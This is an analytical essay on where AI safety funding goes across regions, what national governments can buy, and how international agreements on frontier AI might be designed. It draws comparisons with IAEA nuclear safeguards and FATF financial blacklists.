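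Nobody has measured how much safety funding reduces the risk, so well-informed funders could disagree about whether the reduction reaches that level. An unusually good project could do far better than average. The total is also rough, because it counts some money twice and includes the largest funder's spending on other catastrophic risks.

The two grants also differ in how likely they are to succeed. The preparation in C has a 1-in-20 chance of preventing the epidemic, while a global grant that saves as many lives in expectation has about a 1-in-33,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Someone who cares only about expected lives would be indifferent between them.

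A funder who distrusts estimates of very small effects, or who wants to check afterwards whether the money did any good, would probably choose the epidemic preparation. A drill can show whether C's hospitals respond faster, but no test can detect a 0.003-point fall in the worldwide figure. A funder who gives great weight to future generations would lean towards the global grant, because a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be more likely to do permanent damage.

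### Where the money and staff are

Most safety money comes from a few funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the total Manifund lists for 2026. It has allocated $1 billion to catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The next largest funder is the OpenAI Foundation, at an estimated $250 million.

Staff and new offices are concentrated in a few cities. The OpenAI Foundation is hiring for 15 roles, all in San Francisco, and BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers, moved its headquarters there in 2026. The research organisation GovAI opened a new office in London and plans a larger presence in Washington, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Some funds accept applicants from only one or two countries. The AI training-data company Mercor limits its $5 million fund to people based in the United States or Britain, and AI Forge,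 a US government programme, is open only to American universities.

Very different amounts reach other regions:

| Recipient or programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra funding for Britain's AI Security Institute, October 2026 | $161 million |
| Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant | $160 million |
| Astralis Foundation's planned funding for 2026, mainly for Asia and Europe | About $100 million |
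| Coefficient Giving's safety grants in Latin America | About $800,000 in total |
| Two grants to AI Safety South Africa | $251,000 |
| One place on a three-month fellowship in Cape Town | $20,500 |

The figure for Latin America is an estimate from *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a Brazilian researcher's survey of the region. One $160 million grant is 200 times that estimate.

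This concentration partly follows the risk. A funder who wants to prevent a misaligned system from being built has good reason to pay for work near American laboratories, which have most of the compute. The case of China is less clear. Its laboratories are the closest rivals to the American ones, yet its main body for international discussion of AI safety, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has no staff and almost no budget, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes*. The notes describe the association, a network of existing institutions, as working well anyway.

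China does have AI safety researchers. ETO's *AI safety*, a count of English-language articles on the subject, found Chinese authors on 12% of those published between 2019 and 2024, and American authors on 21%. Over those years China's output grew by 365% and the United States' by 66%. Counting work published in Chinese would raise China's share.

China may therefore resemble region B, with less risk than the United States but more room for an extra grant to help. That depends on whether foreign money can influence how Chinese developers train and test their models, which may be difficult for political reasons. Astralis, a UK organisation with a Swedish sister foundation, is one funder trying to find out by paying for safety work and international cooperation in Asia, including China. It takes no money from major AI companies or governments. For a funder deciding whether to join it, evidence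 about which projects have changed developers' behaviour would be more useful than a better estimate of China's risk.

### The case for funding the Global South

One argument for funding work in poorer countries is that it is cheap. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* put the full cost of a place in Cape Town at about $20,500, nearly half of it for the fellow's stipend. More than 1,000 people applied, and the organisers had money for six fellows and room for up to nine more. Those nine places would have cost about $185,000, less than the $200,000 that BlueDot will pay to help one person move into AI safety or biosecurity.

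Training researchers cheaply in Cape Town doesn't necessarily address Africa's risks. The fellowship recruited worldwide, matched fellows with mentors at institutions such as MIT, Oxford and Google DeepMind, and focused on subjects such as the safety of systems with many AI agents. A funder with no interest in regional risk could support it as an inexpensive way to train researchers. But its organisers also hope to give African researchers a way into the field and to coordinate responses to AI risk on the continent.

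Another argument is that even modest grants could matter because so little has been spent. *Latin America in search of its stake* found no university laboratory devoted to technical AI safety anywhere in the region. Two of the region's best-known training programmes, Condor Camp in Brazil and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. The largest remaining community, in Buenos Aires, has a couple of hundred members and produces research mostly through short workshops and volunteers. No Latin American government runs a working AI safety institute, and Kenya is the only country in the Global South that belongs to the international network of such institutes.

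A region's neglect strengthens the case for funding it only if there is enough risk there to remove. In the three-region example, a grant could eliminate half of C's risk and still be the worst way to reduce the worldwide figure. The essay *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* says that frontier AI is arriving in Africa before the continent's institutions are ready, and calls the lack of attention "a civilisational-scale oversight". A large population with weak institutions could suffer badly from AI, but this doesn't show that a global catastrophe is likely to start there. The argument for funding neglected regions is much stronger if the funder values preventing regional disasters for their own sake.

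For a funder concerned only with the worldwide figure, the best argument for supporting work in poorer countries is that it can reduce risk elsewhere. MiJaBench, a set of tests in English and Portuguese led by Brazilian researchers, found that how often a model refused harmful requests could change sharply depending on which minority group they targeted. American developers could use such results to fix this weakness in models used worldwide. Espinoza and colleagues make a similar point about medical research. If results from one group of patients also help doctors treat others, counting only the benefit to the first group underestimates the research's value.

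If a $500,000 testing project in C helped developers in A cut their risk by 1%, the worldwide figure would fall by about 0.04 points. That is less than a tenth of what the grant in B achieved, but the project costs a twentieth as much, so it would reduce risk about 1.6 times as much per dollar. If it cut A's risk by only 0.5%, B would be better value. The answer depends on whether developers in A change their models because of the tests, so a funder could ask them to commit to that before it pays for the project.

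African institutions have received some larger grants. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) says the center has a team of 13 and several years of funding for a new African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, a joint project with the University of Cape Town. The money comes from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry, which also supported the work of one author of the Africa-focused evaluation paper by Ireri and colleagues.

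Some spending that looks like safety funding has a different purpose. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* announced the hub alongside a research alliance worth more than 5 million Canadian dollars. The alliance will study which AI tools help people in low- and middle-income countries and who benefits. The results could help a health ministry decide whether to buy an AI assistant, but a study of average benefits might not reveal a rare failure that could kill thousands.

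*Latin America in search of its stake* also warns against depending on a few foreign funders, because local institutions may see safety programmes as part of an American agenda and a single funder's failure can end many programmes at once. The collapse of the cryptocurrency company FTX, whose founder had been a major donor, ended outreach projects in the region this way. A grant spread over ten years may therefore achieve more than the same amount spent in one, even if its first-year results look less impressive.

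### What national governments can buy

A government has duties to its own population that a global funder doesn't have, so the two can disagree even when they accept the same estimates. Suppose region C is a single country of 60 million people, and that a global catastrophe would kill a tenth of the population of every country. C's government has $10 million and two options:

| Option | Expected lives saved in C | Expected lives saved worldwide |
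|---|---|---|
| Halve the 0.1% chance that a global catastrophe starts in C | About 2,800 | About 390,000 |
| Halve the 10% chance of the epidemic in C | 25,000 | 25,000 |

If the government counts only its own citizens, preparing for the epidemic is about nine times as good as improving laboratory safety in C. A global funder would find laboratory safety about 16 times as good, and neither would be mistaken. The funder could offer to pay for laboratory safety in C while the government spent its own money on hospitals. Both would then be better off than if the government had to pay for everything.

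C's government also can't easily buy its preferred option, a one-quarter reduction in the risk in B. That would save about 29,000 lives in C, slightly more than preparing for the epidemic. But the government has no authority over B's laboratories, and its voters might object to paying for safety staff at rich foreign companies.

Unlike foundations, governments can require hospitals to keep backup systems, make companies report accidents, and raise far more money through taxes and borrowing. The extra £120 million that Britain plans to spend on its AI Security Institute is 16 times the whole budget in the example. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the same package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to defend against biological threats. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026)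 also lists £70 million for a centre on software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national cyber defence programme.

The cyber defences will mainly protect people in Britain. The institute tests the most powerful models before release, so most of the people who benefit from its work live elsewhere. Britain still has a selfish reason to pay for the tests, because they can warn British officials early of an attack that a new model makes possible. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to share information about frontier AI risks and to look into coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). This could keep them from both paying for the same tests.

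Because governments spend so much, a foundation can sometimes do more by influencing their budgets than by adding to them. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, treats the survival of Britain's safety institutions as a funding priority and says political support for them has weakened. A small grant that made the institute even slightly more likely to survive could be worth more than the same amount spent on extra tests. The new £120 million makes closure look less likely for now, which reduces the value of such a grant.

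On June 8, 2026, Germany decided to create an AI safety and security institute, but Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, describe its scope as unsettled. If Britain already tests a model for dangerous capabilities and shares the results, repeating the test in Germany would add little beyond a check on Britain's work. Germany could learn more by studying how its own hospitals and power companies would cope with an attack that used the model, since no foreign institute is likely to do this for it.

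For that purpose, comparing German hospitals with German power companies would be more useful than comparing Germany with France. Gandhi and colleagues designed their framework for whole countries but say that others could adapt it to regions, cities or economic sectors. A health minister who learned that hospitals in one state took 60 days to install urgent software fixes, while those in other states took three, would know where to send engineers.

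## International agreements: who must join and on what terms

A health minister can send engineers to the country's own hospitals, but stopping a dangerous training run abroad takes an agreement between governments. Which governments have to join depends on how the risk works.

### Weakest links and large actors

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods by whose efforts decide the result. Some depend on a single best effort, as when one country with the right rocket could deflect an asteroid and save everyone. Others depend on the weakest link. Smallpox could have spread again from any country where it survived, so the world wasn't safe until Somalia had recorded the last natural case in 1977. Barrett also discusses mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do.

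The number of countries that must promise not to build dangerous AI depends on how many could build it. If each country had a 1% chance of breaking its promise, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would break it would be about 2% with two countries and about 85% with 190. Negotiators dealing with two countries need to know both very well, while those dealing with 190 need to know which are most likely to cheat.

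Frontier training is still close to the first case, because the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, but that may change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years. Many more countries could then afford it, and the outcome would depend on the least careful of them.

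Misuse of open-weight models is a weakest-link problem in one respect. If five of the six leading developers withhold models that can help design pathogens and the sixth publishes one, criminals everywhere can download it. Only the countries that host those six developers need to agree on a rule about publication. Countries that host none of them, such as Kenya, would matter more for detecting the resulting outbreak, since a disease that one country misses for three months, as Guinea did with Ebola, can reach its neighbours. Under a treaty on this risk, a few countries might agree to restrict releases and every country might agree to report outbreaks.

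Worldwide lock-in through dominance depends on the few states and companies that could gain an overwhelming lead in AI, which also have the most to lose from a treaty that restrained them. An agreement on exports of surveillance systems would achieve little if it left out either China or the United States, because buyers could still turn to the least careful seller. A regional body such as the African Union may have more influence over a takeover confined to one country than a worldwide treaty would.

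### Three proposed agreements

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². The limit is low enough to prohibit a new model trained with as much computation as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research into better algorithms, because these might eventually make small computers powerful enough to be dangerous.

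Scher and colleagues think the halt has to cover every country. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. They propose that the two countries bring in the rest by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and by threatening sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger measures to disrupt the project.

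Inspectors would need to know where each country's chips are, how their owners use them and which researchers have the skills to improve frontier AI (probably thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide). Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. None of this requires a probability of catastrophe for each country. The case for signing rests on a worldwide probability. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. A government that thought the chance was 0.1% might refuse to give up decades of progress, and knowing its own share of the risk probably wouldn't change its mind.

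The draft's supporters also have to persuade governments to accept its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet, that the United States would lose its lead and that inspections could expose secrets. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions later.

Certification would require different information. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would judge whether a country's oversight of AI met an agreed minimum standard. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. A country might have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate, so governments that wanted to avoid enforcement would have to oppose it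 together.

National regulators would deal directly with the laboratories, which would protect company secrets better than visits from foreign inspectors. The organisation could offer to monitor companies for states without enough staff. Certification would also discourage developers from moving to countries with weaker rules.

The threat of lost trade would work much better against small countries than large ones. Few governments could realistically shut out American AI, and the US government can cut off other countries' access to American models, as it briefly did in June 2026. Customs officers would also have trouble finding out which AI helped design a car part. And because the proposal covers only civilian AI, a military laboratory in a certified country could still train a dangerous system.

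The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, has proposed a compact that would require less. The commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes rules limited to four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. The rules would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. Developers would test these systems before release and report serious incidents, perhaps within 72 hours.

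| Proposal | Who has to join | What organisers need to know about each country |
|---|---|---|
| Halt on superintelligence | The United States and China first, then every country | Location and use of chips, size of training runs, work of key researchers |
| Jurisdictional certification | A small group at first, then any country that wants to trade freely | Whether its laws and regulators meet the standard |
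| Compact on four dangers | Mainly countries with developers above the computing threshold | Whether those developers test their models and report incidents |

The commentary argues that governments are starting to agree about the worst dangers, but its American example, a June 2026 executive order, is less encouraging. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it rejects mandatory licensing. Governments that worry about the same pathogen can still disagree about whether to require companies to test for it.

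### What other countries could contribute

Writers who focus on the weakest link have a reason to include every country in an agreement. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) opens with a warning from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that one badly governed country or company could undermine the rules everywhere else. Abungu, Malonza and Adan argue that India, Singapore and some coalitions of countries in the Global South could affect whether anyone builds a catastrophically misaligned system.

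Three of the four claims are about how developers build AI. These countries could host supercomputers or data centres for large training runs, their workers rate models' answers and developers use the ratings in training, and their engineers could retrain a published model into something more dangerous. Each claim is conditional, and they imply different amounts of influence. A government can inspect a data centre it hosts or cut its power, but it has less control when it regulates people who rate answers, because the developer can hire people elsewhere unless several countries act together.

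The fourth claim is that developing countries could make a strict treaty much harder to negotiate if they came to see highly capable AI as essential to their development. They have influenced international rules before, for example by arguing that public health should come before drug patents. This precedent is strongest for agreements that need broad support. The United States and China could limit their own largest training runs without a United Nations vote, but they would need help to find chips hidden in other countries.

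In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) show that AI middle powers have given themselves few legal powers over general-purpose AI. They define AI middle powers as jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but influence how others sell and use models. The 20 jurisdictions include the European Union, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers checked the legal texts for provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting, and recorded which were missing as well as which existed.

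Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all provisions were legally binding. Only the European Union required model developers to carry out evaluations. If certification depended on such a requirement, at least 19 of the 20 jurisdictions would have to change their rules, unless the organisation counted EU law for any member states in the sample. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to cover what people do with a system as what the system can do, so a regulator might be unable to act until someone misused a model.

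How much these gaps matter depends on where developers train. A duty to evaluate frontier models has no effect in a country without a frontier developer, unless it also applies to foreign companies that sell there. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether such rules influence foreign models. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe. The other is that Europe's code of practice calls for changes to the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would cost too much, so users elsewhere benefit too. A treaty negotiator could use the second argument to ask middle powers for common rules on models, but only if their combined market is large enough that developers would want to stay.

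Middle powers don't all want the same rules. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sort countries by capability and by priorities. They measure capability in five areas: infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and institutions. The result is four types:

| Type | Main priority | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Using AI for development | Most members of the African Union |
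| Rule-balancing | Adopting outside rules on safety and compliance | The ASEAN countries of South-East Asia |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Independence in technology and regulation | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates |
| External-embedding | Working through regional and international bodies | Pacific island states, Caribbean countries |

Cai and Guan expect these countries to cooperate on particular issues, such as affordable computing and data in local languages, rather than form a single bloc. This is useful to a negotiator, who could offer a development-first country computing and offer India a role in writing standards. The types are much less useful for judging danger, because a country's type doesn't show what developers are training there.

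Some of the report's indicators would also mislead an inspector. It cites a count of 4,438 data centres in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and Britain, 369 in China and 260 in all of Africa. By that measure Germany ranks ahead of China, though China has the world's second-largest share of AI compute. Most data centres store files and run websites, so a treaty on frontier training would have to count AI chips instead of buildings.

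Regional organisations could make negotiations easier. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues in a 2025/26 project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, compares Latin America, which has no regional framework for AI, with the African Union, which has one. The team surveyed and interviewed experts, reviewed published research, and used the answers to trace how local conditions affect which forms of cooperation are possible and what those achieve.

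The experts rated military use of AI as the most severe risk. They said the main barriers to acting early were a lack of political priority, legal authority, technical knowledge and common interests. They trusted companies least, even though companies have most of the expertise. Ebner and colleagues concluded that governments could cooperate soonest on training, incident reporting and a shared vocabulary for risks, because none of these requires revealing sensitive details. Ebner and colleagues think a binding agreement in Latin America is unlikely in the short term, and recommend starting with voluntary rules and informal talks that include researchers and civil society.

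The comparison suggests that a negotiator could begin with one organisation in Africa but would probably have to approach Brazil, Chile and Mexico separately in Latin America. It rests on expert opinions about what might work, and doesn't show that the African Union's framework has reduced any risk.

### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has treated countries differently for decades. Under its "state-level concept", inspectors consider a country as a whole as well as its individual sites, including its nuclear industry, its record-keeping and how well it has cooperated in the past. Two countries with similar reactors may therefore get different inspections. Many of these characteristics are hard to measure meaningfully, so inspectors have to use their judgement.

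When the agency's board reviewed a report on the concept in September 2013, the report met a "decidedly vitriolic response" from some governments, according to Laura Rockwood's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Some states used the occasion to question inspection measures already in place. The agency spent much of the next year consulting its members. In *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014), it clarified the concept and stressed that the concept stayed within existing law.

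The IAEA went ahead anyway, and by 2016 it had updated its safeguards approaches for the first 53 states, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). An interview with a former IAEA official in Gevorgyan (2026), *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, shows that the agency's objectivity is still disputed. An AI inspectorate that treated Kenya and India differently would face the same accusation of bias. It could defend itself more easily if the difference depended on something both countries could count, such as chips.

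Another IAEA rule shows the danger of exempting countries that seem safe. In 1974 the agency standardised a "small quantities protocol" for states with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA says the original text suspended a state's duty to provide an initial report on its material and the agency's right to make checks there. Inspectors therefore couldn't verify that a state still qualified for the exemption.

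The board recognised this as a weakness in 2005 and approved a stricter text. Nearly 20 years later, 15 states still had the old text, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, and the agency no longer draws conclusions about whether they comply. An AI treaty could repeat the mistake by exempting every country without a large data centre. If an exempt country later rented land to a foreign developer, inspectors would have no right to visit.

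### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, reviews how well countries meet them and names those with serious weaknesses. Countries on its "grey list" have promised to fix their problems by agreed dates (FATF, *grey list*, 2026), while those on the "black list" face stronger measures. North Korea, Iran and Myanmar were on the black list in October 2026, according to the Finnish regulator's *International cooperation* (FIN-FSA, 2026). That month the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list, and warned Vietnam that it was moving too slowly.

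Grey-listing is costly even though the FATF doesn't require banks to make extra checks on grey-listed countries. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found a large reduction in the money flowing into these countries. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or about $420 million to $850 million in an economy the size of Kenya's.

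Some of this harm can fall on ordinary people. The FATF tells its members not to cut off whole groups of customers, but *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how listing can still raise banks' compliance costs and make it harder for people to get financial services. RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* says uniform criteria are unfair to countries with few resources.

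The system does get results, at least formally. The Commonwealth Lawyers Association counted 22 African states that the FATF grey-listed in its fourth round of reviews, and 14 of them had left the list by February 2026. Four more left in June and October. Countries spent an average of about three years on the list. Leaving it shows that a government satisfied the reviewers, but it doesn't prove that money laundering fell.

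The FATF has also responded to complaints about fairness. FATF (2024) announced criteria meant to focus on the countries that pose the greatest risk to the financial system. According to Financial Institutions News, the FATF now gives priority to its own members, rich countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It won't prioritise the least developed countries unless it agrees they pose a significant risk. Unlike the IAEA's original exemption, this leaves the FATF free to investigate a poor country if the risk from that country grows. An AI body could similarly focus on countries with many chips while keeping the right to inspect the others.

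### Whether to publish regional estimates

If an AI body had estimates for each country, it would have to decide whether to publish them. Inspectors and aid money are limited, and public estimates would let donors see which countries need help and let treaty members ask more of the countries that pose the greatest danger to others. Publication would also let outsiders find mistakes. Researchers could show how poorly the Global Health Security Index matched early Covid-19 deaths only because its scores were public.

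The FATF's experience suggests that a bad rating can itself do harm. An AI rating might deter investors less, since banks have no legal duties tied to it, but it could still lead a technology company to build its data centre in another country. The estimates behind it would also be far less reliable than a review of banking laws, so a country might lose investment because a few forecasters were wrong by a factor of ten.

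Governments would then have a reason to hide problems. If reporting an AI accident brought in $10 million of aid but risked a rating that cost $400 million in lost investment, few finance ministers would want to report it. Many countries already lack good reporting systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report cautions against treating the assessment as a ranking, but once scores are public, newspapers can rank the countries anyway.

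A low risk rating can also cause problems, because a government could cite its country's tiny share of the world's risk to refuse inspections at the same time as a developer was looking for a country with few rules. And a detailed list of countries with weak hospitals and power grids would help attackers.

Private assessments avoid much of the harm that publishing them could cause. A development bank could tell a health ministry which hospitals to protect first without telling investors or criminals. But other countries couldn't check a private assessment, and secrecy would make accusations of bias harder to answer. Publishing the method and letting each government see and challenge its own results would help, though a government could still ignore the results.

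Giving a country's risk as a range is more honest than giving a single number, but it doesn't remove the stigma, because a cautious investor may look only at the upper end. Ranges are also a poor basis for legal duties. If a treaty required inspections in any country with a risk above 1%, a country with an estimate of 0.5–10% could argue that it was exempt, and its neighbours could argue the opposite. Countries would have less room to dispute a limit on chips or training runs.

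Common minimum duties would deal best with countries that want to opt out. Every member could declare its large groups of AI chips, let inspectors check the declaration and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A country with no such chips could declare zero with almost no effort. Countries above a certain number of chips would accept further duties, such as testing models before release. Negotiators could agree on these duties without agreeing on any probability of catastrophe.

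Even minimum duties would be hard for governments with few trained staff. Cai and Guan recommend phasing in obligations for them, and the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose could carry out some of these duties. But inspectors would need the right to visit from the first day, or the treaty would have the same gap as the small quantities protocol.

Even if every member country had the same duties, donors wouldn't know from those duties which clinics need generators, so aid agencies would still have to assess each country's vulnerability. The agencies could keep an assessment private at first and give that country's government a year to act. If officials did nothing and people remained in danger, publishing a summary without the technical details could put pressure on those officials at home.
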